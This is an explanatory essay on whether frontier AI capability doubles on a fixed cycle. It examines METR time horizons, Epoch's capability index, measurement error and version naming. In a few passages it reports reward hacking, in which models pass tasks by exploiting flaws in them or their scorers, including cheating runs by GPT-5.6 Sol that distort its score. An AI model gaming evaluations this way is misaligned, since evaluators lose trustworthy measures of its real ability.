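# Does frontier AI capability double on a steady cycle? Reading the jumps between model versions

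## The claim that AI capability doubles on a fixed cycle

Frontier AI models are the language models at or near the highest measured capability on a given date. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Many accounts say that frontier capability doubles at regular intervals, much as Moore's law observes that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This claim rests mostly on one chart, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, published in March 2025. Researchers and Wall Street investors now study the chart closely, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

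The chart plots each model's release date against its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR estimates this from a model's successes and failures on a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

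In the original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR repeated the exercise with a larger set of tasks and found faster doubling among recent models, every 131 days (a little over four months) for those released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, mistakenly gives the original plot's finding as four months instead of seven.

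Claims about the length of software tasks AI can complete tend to become claims about AI in general when they are retold. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes AI as "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) infers from the same doubling that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" and will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years, though it adds that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the chart, was more guarded. It said that capabilities were rising very rapidly "in some sense" and that the link to real-world impact was unclear.

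The chart appeals partly because older measures of progress gave no long trend line. A benchmark tests AI capability with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a scoring rule. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon come close to full marks on each benchmark, researchers write a harder one, and the two sets of scores can't be joined into one trend. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts easy and hard ones on one scale, so GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, can share a chart with models that handle tasks of several hours.

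Each point on the chart marks a release, when a developer makes a model available to outside users. A version is a named member of a developer's series, such as Claude Opus 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. A jump is the difference in score between two successive models or versions.

### Doubling on a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the step from 2 seconds to 4 seconds takes up as much height as the step from 2 hours to 4 hours. METR's vertical axis is usually of this kind. If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

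h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/T)

and its logarithm to base 2 is log₂ h₀ + t/T. That is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T. Constant doubling therefore looks straight on the chart. If the doubling time shrinks, the line bends upwards, and if it lengthens, the line flattens, even though the horizon itself may still be growing by more hours each month than before.

A doubling time of T months means 12/T doublings in a year, and so growth by a factor of 2^(12/T).

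| Doubling time | Doublings per year | Growth per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3× | 5.8 years |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 8× | 3.3 years |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10× | 3.0 years |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 17× | 2.4 years |

Shortening the doubling time by a few months makes a large difference to annual growth. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* converts the old seven-month figure into growth of about 3.3 times a year and puts the newer pace at about ten times, which corresponds to a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR's figure of 89 days, taken at face value, would give seventeenfold annual growth.

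The doubling time can also be calculated from the jump between two models. Going from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings, in 35 months. That is one doubling every 4.7 months. But the Opus 4.6 estimate is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The doubling time is 5.5 months at the lower figure and 3.5 months at the upper one, before allowing for any error in the GPT-4 estimate.

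### Four readings of the claim

The claim that AI capability doubles every few months can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that capability is rising. It requires only a ranking of models and is hard to dispute. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that capability has any usable scale but accepts that benchmark scores put models in roughly the right order.

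A stronger reading is that capability rises exponentially on some scale, but the same progress can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. The research group Epoch AI, for example, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. If models gained five points every four months, their ECI scores would rise linearly while their time horizons grew exponentially, doubling about every four months.

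There is no better reason to equate capability with one scale than with the other. Lewis argues that statements about how fast AI is improving require an interval scale, on which each extra unit always means the same amount of "better", just as each extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter". Benchmark data, Lewis argues, may show that one model is better than another but not how many times better. Minutes do form a proper scale, but they measure tasks. A model that can handle tasks twice as long has a doubled horizon, but "twice as capable" has no settled meaning. O'Neill and colleagues therefore need a separate argument to get from task length to capability.

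The third reading adds that the doubling time is constant over the whole period. Growth can look exponential even if the doubling time changes. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. A fixed cycle, measured perfectly, would give the same figure each time. The differences could reflect a real change of pace or noise in a small number of data points.

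People who judge each new model by whether it "keeps to the line" often have a fourth claim in mind, that every version should bring roughly one doubling. Under this claim progress is measured per version, while under the third reading it is measured per month. The two agree only if releases are one doubling time apart. An invented series illustrates the difference. The horizon doubles exactly every four months, and a company releases five versions in a year.

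| Version | Month of release | Time horizon | Multiple of previous version | Doublings in the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 60 min | – | – |
| 1.1 | 2 | 85 min | 1.4× | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 240 min | 2.8× | 1.5 |
| 2.1 | 9 | 285 min | 1.2× | 0.25 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 480 min | 1.7× | 0.75 |

The doubling time never changes, and no version brings exactly one doubling. Under constant doubling, the number of doublings in a jump equals the time between releases divided by the doubling time. An observer who looked only at the jumps would report a breakthrough at 2.0 and a stall at 2.1, even though only the time between releases varied. The fourth claim, that each version brings one doubling, can also hold while the third, that the doubling time is constant, fails. If a company held back every version until its horizon had doubled, each jump would be one doubling, however long that took.

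Real jumps reflect both this effect and measurement error. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and that the estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. That is roughly 1.3 doublings, where a steady four-month cycle would predict 0.6, or a horizon of just under 8 hours. Both that figure and the 6.4 hours that a seven-month cycle would predict are well within the newer model's confidence interval, so this jump alone cannot show whether the pace had changed.

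### Inputs are a separate quantity

Growth charts also commonly show training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), spending and parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model). In a passage on the exponential growth of model capabilities, O'Neill and colleagues cite the seven-month doubling of task length alongside the training compute of frontier models, which doubled every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. But compute is an input to training, distinct from the capability developers hope to get from it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) distinguishes the inputs to AI research from the process by which researchers convert them and from the resulting improvements in models. The capability gained from doubling compute has to be measured, and it can change as training methods improve.

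Some evidence suggests that training scale and capability can grow at quite different rates. Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that developers had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results). Progress that year was perhaps somewhat faster than before, but there were no very large jumps.

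Capability has also risen with little visible change in pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after that phase. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, hardly differ. By Lee's account, GPT-5.2 had a horizon about half that of Claude Opus 4.6, or some 6 hours, against 4 minutes for GPT-4. That is more than six doublings, and thezvi credits nearly all of the gain to later stages of training and the shift to "reasoning" models. Perplexity is strictly a result of training, not an input, and changes in how models split text into units may distort the comparison. Still, anyone who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the progress recorded on METR's chart.

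Researchers disagree about whether faster growth in inputs explains a faster rise in capability. METR investigated the AI company Anthropic in 2026 and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings may be compatible, because spending covers more than training compute.

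### Why a chart might look regular

If the points on a capability chart lie close to a straight line, the simplest explanation is a real and steady trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that METR estimates its horizons without using release dates, so the exponential pattern in its chart is an empirical finding, which they do not challenge. The trend also holds under some changes of method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons of individual models moved much more. That test does not cover one possible bias. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, the human times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest, and the doubling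 time could change.

The scale used to measure difficulty can also affect the shape of the trend line. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely increases with the time a task takes humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and take up the same height on the chart. Most of this flat range lies between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and o1, at 40 minutes, so some of the doublings between them may have required little improvement in capability. The choice of tasks matters too. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed.

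A third possibility is the choice of models. A chart that includes only models that beat every earlier one cannot show a decline, and it will look smoother than a chart of all releases. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new task set, in part because some of the others were far from the frontier at release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the chart, warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

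Release timing can also change the conclusion a chart supports. Each point marks the date a company released a model, which may be months after the model was finished. Releases at even intervals can make uneven progress look steady, and a backlog of models released together can look like a sudden acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that this reading no longer works once the unreleased models are included.

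Finally, the regularity may partly reflect the choice of curve. METR first fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to estimate its horizon, then fits a trend to the horizons. For the first step, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how METR corrected a mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered some recent values by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and METR expects such modelling choices to matter more as models come closer to solving the whole task set. For the second step, METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential trends on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted far better. It set aside the logistic curve, which rises like an exponential and later levels off, because it saw no sign of a slowdown. However, the early part of a logistic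 curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so a good exponential fit over those six years cannot show how long the doubling will last.

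## How test results become a capability score

On METR's tests, a model either completes a task or fails it. A formula turns hundreds of these results into one number, and the formula partly determines what it means for that number to double. Most arguments about the pace of AI progress rely on METR's time horizon, measured in hours of human work, or Epoch AI's ECI, measured in points. Both scores use item response theory, a set of statistical techniques, also used in school and university testing, for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items from the same answers.

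### From test runs to a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It says it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. According to Nguyen and Fithian, there are typically about four attempts per task. METR keeps the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the arithmetic mean does. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the arithmetic mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. For 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's figure instead.

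The case for measuring difficulty in time rests on how AI agents fail. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools, such as a command line. In 2025 METR argued that agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step, so longer tasks should be harder for them. Its results supported this, since the time human experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

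METR then connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its interaction with the task. After adjusting the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, METR starts six independent runs of every task in the main set, a total of around 1,000. An automatic scorer marks each run. Staff also look for reward hacking, in which a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scorer instead of doing the intended work. Language models and keyword searches flag some of the suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide the final scores.

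For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time for the task, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely and negative when failure is. The number α sets the model's overall level, and β is the amount by which its log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR estimates both from the model's runs, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds reach zero:

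h₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80% success the odds are four to one, so the log-odds are ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

An invented model shows the calculation. Suppose it attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths, six times each.

| Human time | log₂ of minutes | Successes in 60 runs | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 2 | 55 | 92% | 2.4 |
| 16 min | 4 | 46 | 77% | 1.2 |
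| 64 min | 6 | 30 | 50% | 0 |
| 4.3 hours | 8 | 14 | 23% | −1.2 |
| 17 hours | 10 | 5 | 8% | −2.4 |

The log-odds fall by 1.2 for every two doublings of task length, so β is 0.6. They reach zero at log₂ t = 6, so α is 3.6. The 50% horizon is 2^(3.6/0.6) = 2⁶ = 64 minutes, and the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes. If a successor has the same β but an α of 4.2, its 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. Its success rate on 64-minute tasks is 65%, compared with 50% for the older model. Doubling the horizon therefore corresponds to a fairly ordinary improvement in test results.

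A model with a horizon of 64 minutes doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the first task suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model works by itself, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

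The stricter 80% horizon is calculated from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR, a main contributor to the original research, points out that the curve cannot bend separately at its top and bottom. If a model improves on tasks where it used to succeed 20% of the time, refitting may flatten the curve and lower the model's 80% horizon. METR has also tried a version of the method in which all models share a single β. The 80% horizon is then the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model (about a fifth if β is 0.6), so charts of the two have the same shape. Nguyen and Fithian found that the shared-β version predicted held-out results better than METR's standard version on all but one of 12 measures.

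Horizons at higher reliability levels can't be measured yet. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

METR's method needs a human time for every task, which rules out most existing benchmarks. The combined scale in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does without human times. The item response formula behind this kind of score is

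p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test and a is its discrimination, or how sharply results improve as ability rises past the difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. In the ECI, each "test" is a whole benchmark, and p is the share of its marks a model is expected to get.

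No model needs results on every benchmark, as long as enough models have results on more than one. In the invented example below, models X and Z have no benchmark in common.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | – |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | – | 73% |

Suppose that a is 1 for both benchmarks, and set the difficulty of A at 0. Model X scores 50% on A, so its ability is also 0. Y scores 88% on A, which puts its ability at 2. Y scores 27% on B, so B's difficulty is one unit above Y's ability, at 3. Z scores 73% on B, so its ability is one unit above B's difficulty, at 4. Z is therefore four units above X, and only Y's results connect the two.

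In practice, a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from many overlapping results. In the example, if Y had been trained on the answers to A, the method would overestimate Y's ability, and therefore B's difficulty and Z's ability, even though Z was never tested on A. Linking benchmarks through many models reduces this risk. The ECI can also add harder benchmarks to the same scale as models approach the top scores on older ones, which avoids the breaks between benchmarks that made earlier records of progress hard to connect.

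### What can double

A claim that an ECI score has doubled, or has grown by some percentage, has no meaning, because the index has no true zero. Whoever builds it chooses the zero and the size of the unit, as with temperature in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, so the formula predicts the same results. A rise from 140 to 150 would become a rise from 240 to 250, which is still ten points, but the ratio would change from 1.07 to 1.04. Hours do have a true zero, so four hours is twice two hours, and the ratio is the same in minutes.

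Exponential growth in the time horizon should nevertheless appear on the ECI as a straight line. Rewriting METR's curve with the horizon h in place of α shows why:

α − β log₂ t = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

The right-hand side has the same form as a(θ − b), with ability θ corresponding to the logarithm of the time horizon and difficulty b to the logarithm of the human time. METR has in effect built an item response model in which a task's length determines its difficulty. A model's ability on that scale rises by one unit whenever its horizon doubles. If horizons double at a constant rate, ability rises in a straight line, and an ECI that tracks the same ability should do so too. A steady yearly rise in the ECI therefore doesn't show that progress is "only linear", because the same progress can appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

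Whether two differences on the ECI count as equal also depends on the particular S-shaped curve that the index assumes. If one stretched the upper part of the scale and changed the curve to match, the index would predict the same scores, but a steady trend would bend upwards.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. Under this rule, a gain of Δ points multiplies the horizon by 2^(Δ/5), so ten points would mean a fourfold increase. The rule is convenient for estimating the horizons of models that METR has not measured, but errors grow quickly as the gain gets larger. For a gain of 20 points, the rule gives a 16-fold increase, but the increase would be 32-fold if the right figure were four points per doubling, and about tenfold if it were six.

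The rule can also fail for individual models, because the ECI covers a broader set of skills than METR's tasks do. In May 2026 METR could only place an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", near the top of what its tasks can measure. The AI critic Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the same model was not far off the existing trend on the ECI. A converted score also has all the limits of the original measure. Naam argues that extrapolating METR's chart through ECI scores greatly overstates the length of research tasks that models can handle inside AI companies.

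### The task suites and their ceiling

To estimate a model's horizon reliably, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. Otherwise, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies outside the data.

The first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections, according to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. SWAA supplied 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks, ranging from about a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven AI research tasks of at least eight hours. The very short tasks made it possible to give GPT-2 a horizon. Nearly everything between one minute and five hours came from HCAST.

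In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It revised 53 tasks, added 73 HCAST tasks and removed 15 tasks, which brought the total to 228. METR made most of the revisions and removals because tasks had confusing instructions, had faulty scoring or were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. However, METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, one fewer than in TH1, and estimated the rest.

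The new suite narrowed the error bars, but METR thinks its new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because there was no rigid rule for selecting them. Horizons from the two suites therefore measure slightly different things, and a chart that mixes them can show a change of slope that comes from the tasks rather than the models. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the same TH1 tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old software to 6.0 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. These differences are well within the error bars, and they almost disappeared when METR tested three models on the enlarged suite with both the old and new software.

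METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete almost all of it. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report by The Decoder, attributes this to the fact that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

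Marcus objects that the suite lacks long enough tasks only for measuring the 50% horizon, and that it has plenty for the 80% horizon. He is right that an 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, which are more numerous and have more reliable human completion times. But METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so the lack of long tasks can still distort the 80% figure a little, and the 80% chart is not an independent check on the 50% chart.

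### How large the errors are

METR calculates its confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a random sample from its own task families, tasks and runs, allowing repeats, and recalculates the horizon each time. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It shows how much the horizon might have moved if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind, but it does not account for different kinds of task or systematic errors in the human completion times.

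Kwa puts the usual error at about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction, and more for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5, TH1 gave a horizon of 289 minutes and an upper limit 4.4 times as high. The additional long tasks in TH1.1 lowered the upper limit to 2.3 times the new estimate of 320 minutes. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 5 to 66 hours, spans more than three and a half doublings. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit.

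Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because all models attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set of tasks raises every horizon together. Even so, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is just below the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it.

Near the ceiling, the horizon also becomes sensitive to the slope of the curve. Suppose a model completes 80% of the four-hour tasks, and the suite has nothing longer. Its 50% horizon then depends on how quickly the curve would fall beyond the data. With a slope β of 0.8, the horizon is 13 hours, at 0.6 it is 20 hours, and at 0.5 it is 27 hours. The test results provide little evidence for which slope is right.

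In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had changed its horizon estimates by up to 20%. The mistake was in regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted numbers from becoming extreme, usually by pulling them towards zero. If regularisation makes the slope too flat, a model that fails few tasks gets too long a horizon. A weaker model is much less affected because it has plenty of successes and failures on either side of its 50% point. This probably explains why the mistake affected recent horizons most.

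How cheating is scored can cause far larger differences. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them left out, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. The lowest and highest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

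None of these scoring rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure may hide the model's ability to do the task honestly. Counting it as a pass gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding it removes the tasks where the model found a loophole, which may leave few long tasks. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considers the suite reliable, so they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Depending on the scoring rule, the same runs could place GPT-5.6 Sol close to an existing trend line or well above it.

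### What TH2 adds

METR responded to the ceiling with the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which focuses on skills relevant to AI research and development. The extended suite, TH2, includes tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. METR also tested work that calls for judgement by having models design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored, and, in a separate exercise, rate philosophical arguments. Models did poorly on both.

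Longer tasks should bring the 50% point of the best models back within the range of task lengths tested. They also make METR rely more on estimated completion times, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on one task is expensive, and many of them would fail. Using people to score the work lets METR test tasks that no program can mark, but reviewers may disagree, and their quality scores have to be converted to pass or fail before METR can fit the logistic curve.

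The meaning of a time horizon is also less clear for very long tasks. Kwa noted earlier that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaboration. A horizon of several months could mean that a model can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who gets none. METR had no tasks with repeated human feedback, so its data could not show which meaning is right. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

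### Whether the method makes the trend automatic

A sceptic might say that METR's method produces an exponential trend almost automatically. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) and a steady rise in α becomes exponential growth in hours. In the worked example, three equal steps of 0.6 in α raise the success rate on 64-minute tasks from 50% to 65%, then 77%, then 86%. The same steps increase the horizon eightfold, from about one hour to two, then four, then eight and a half.

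The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that α rises steadily over time. METR's method doesn't guarantee this, because it fits the curves without using release dates. If the gains in α had shrunk from 0.6 to 0.3 and then 0.15, the horizon would have grown by factors of 2, 1.4 and 1.2, and the line on the chart would have flattened. The logistic curve makes steady gains in α look exponential in hours, but whether the gains are steady has to be measured.

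METR compared trend lines and found that an exponential fit best. This answers part of the objection, because it shows that horizons measured in hours did not grow by a constant amount each year. But every trend line used the same horizons, so the comparison cannot show whether the logarithm of human time was the right scale of difficulty.

Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption more directly. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the results, requiring only that it rise or stay level as tasks got longer. The curve was nearly a straight line outside a flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes. So the logarithm is a reasonable choice over most of the range, and the sceptic's objection applies mainly to doublings within that stretch.

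The method can also fail visibly, so it does not turn every set of results into a neat exponential. OpenAI built the SWE-Lancer benchmark from paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. Without that correlation, β would be close to zero and the curve would have no meaningful crossing point.

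Kwa's main defence of the trend is that it spans an enormous range of time horizons. He argues that it makes little difference to the slope whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. Reaching Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes takes 15.2 doublings from 0.5 seconds and 12.6 from 3 seconds. A line through those two models alone would therefore give doubling times about a fifth apart, and including the many models in between should reduce the difference. A sixfold error in one model's horizon would ruin a comparison with its neighbour, but it leaves the long-run trend largely intact.

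### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The scale depends on the human times, which Witkin considers METR's most serious weakness. By his count, TH1 used 286 successful human attempts for its 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited the people mainly through its staff's professional networks and paid them by the hour, at $50 to $100, which Witkin thinks rewarded them for working slowly.

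The small sample matters more than the hourly pay. Three people cannot represent all software engineers, so "two hours of human work" means two hours for the kind of person METR hires. Hourly pay can reward slow work, but Witkin also reports large bonuses for speed. The fastest person to complete a task received extra pay equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone had spent on it. On a task that took four hours on average, the fastest person earned four hours' extra pay, while taking an extra hour earned only one. Slow work would have paid off mostly for people who had no hope of winning the bonus.

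An error in METR's task times changes the doubling time only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice too long, and the trend line would move up by one doubling with the same slope. Even an error that varies with task length has a limited effect, because the tasks span a wide range of lengths, which Kwa puts at a factor of about 10,000. If the longest tasks were overestimated by 60% relative to the shortest, with the error building up evenly in between, the doubling time would be wrong by only about 5%.

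The horizons of individual models are far less certain. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts because, according to Kwa, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if an engineer gives up after six hours, that suggests the task takes longer than six hours. When ErnestScribbler counted such failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The choice of average also matters, since Kwa estimates that arithmetic means would have made the recorded times about 25% longer.

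The time a person needs for a task can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Applying the same method to other fields, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that rely on vision, partly because models perceive images poorly, though a person may find such tasks quick and easy. Familiarity with a project distorts the measure as well. METR's testers don't know the project beforehand, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

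Models may already know some of the answers. Witkin notes that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which are probably in training data. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in TH1 to METR's own ratings of this risk. Of these, eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that has seen a solution may complete a task for reasons unrelated to its length. Seen solutions would mostly raise the horizons if they were equally common at every length, but would also make the curve steeper if they were more common among short tasks.

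Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most long tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. The long-run trend covers a wide range of horizons, which protects it from such an error, but the horizons of recent models all lie near the top of that range. If METR's estimates for tasks of eight hours or more were twice as long as the true times, a model that moved from the measured tasks to these longer ones would appear to gain an extra doubling.

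## Version names, release gaps and the size of a jump

Time horizons and ECI scores each describe a single model, so people usually judge the pace of progress by comparing a version's score with the previous version's. But developers have no common rule for numbering versions, and successive versions can come out from a few weeks to more than two years apart.

### What the numbers used to mean

Each new whole-number version of OpenAI's earlier GPT models used about 100 times more training compute than the last, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 broke this pattern. The exact amounts are uncertain, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ calculations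 of pretraining compute to continue the pattern.

The change came from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Pretraining used to take about 100 times more compute than post-training. From around September 2024, new methods produced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more time, data and experiments than competitive pressure allowed. The estimate covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop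 than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described why models are hard to name consistently. A company could once train models of several sizes together and name them as one generation. That stopped working when some sizes took much longer to train than others, and when developers learned to improve a model quickly without changing its size. Amodei would not promise that a Claude 4 would follow Claude 3.5, because a new type of model might lead Anthropic to restart its numbering.

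### Large updates under an old name

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a clearly better model with the same name that October. Some users called the new one "3.6", and Amodei conceded that "we should have had a better name". Anthropic skipped that number and called the next version 3.7. Epoch AI's ECI scores show that version numbers are a poor guide to the gains in this series.

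| Version | Release date | ECI | Days since previous version | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.0 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 October 2024 | 134.3 | 124 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | 125 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 142.3 | 87 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 146.9 | 130 | 4.6 |
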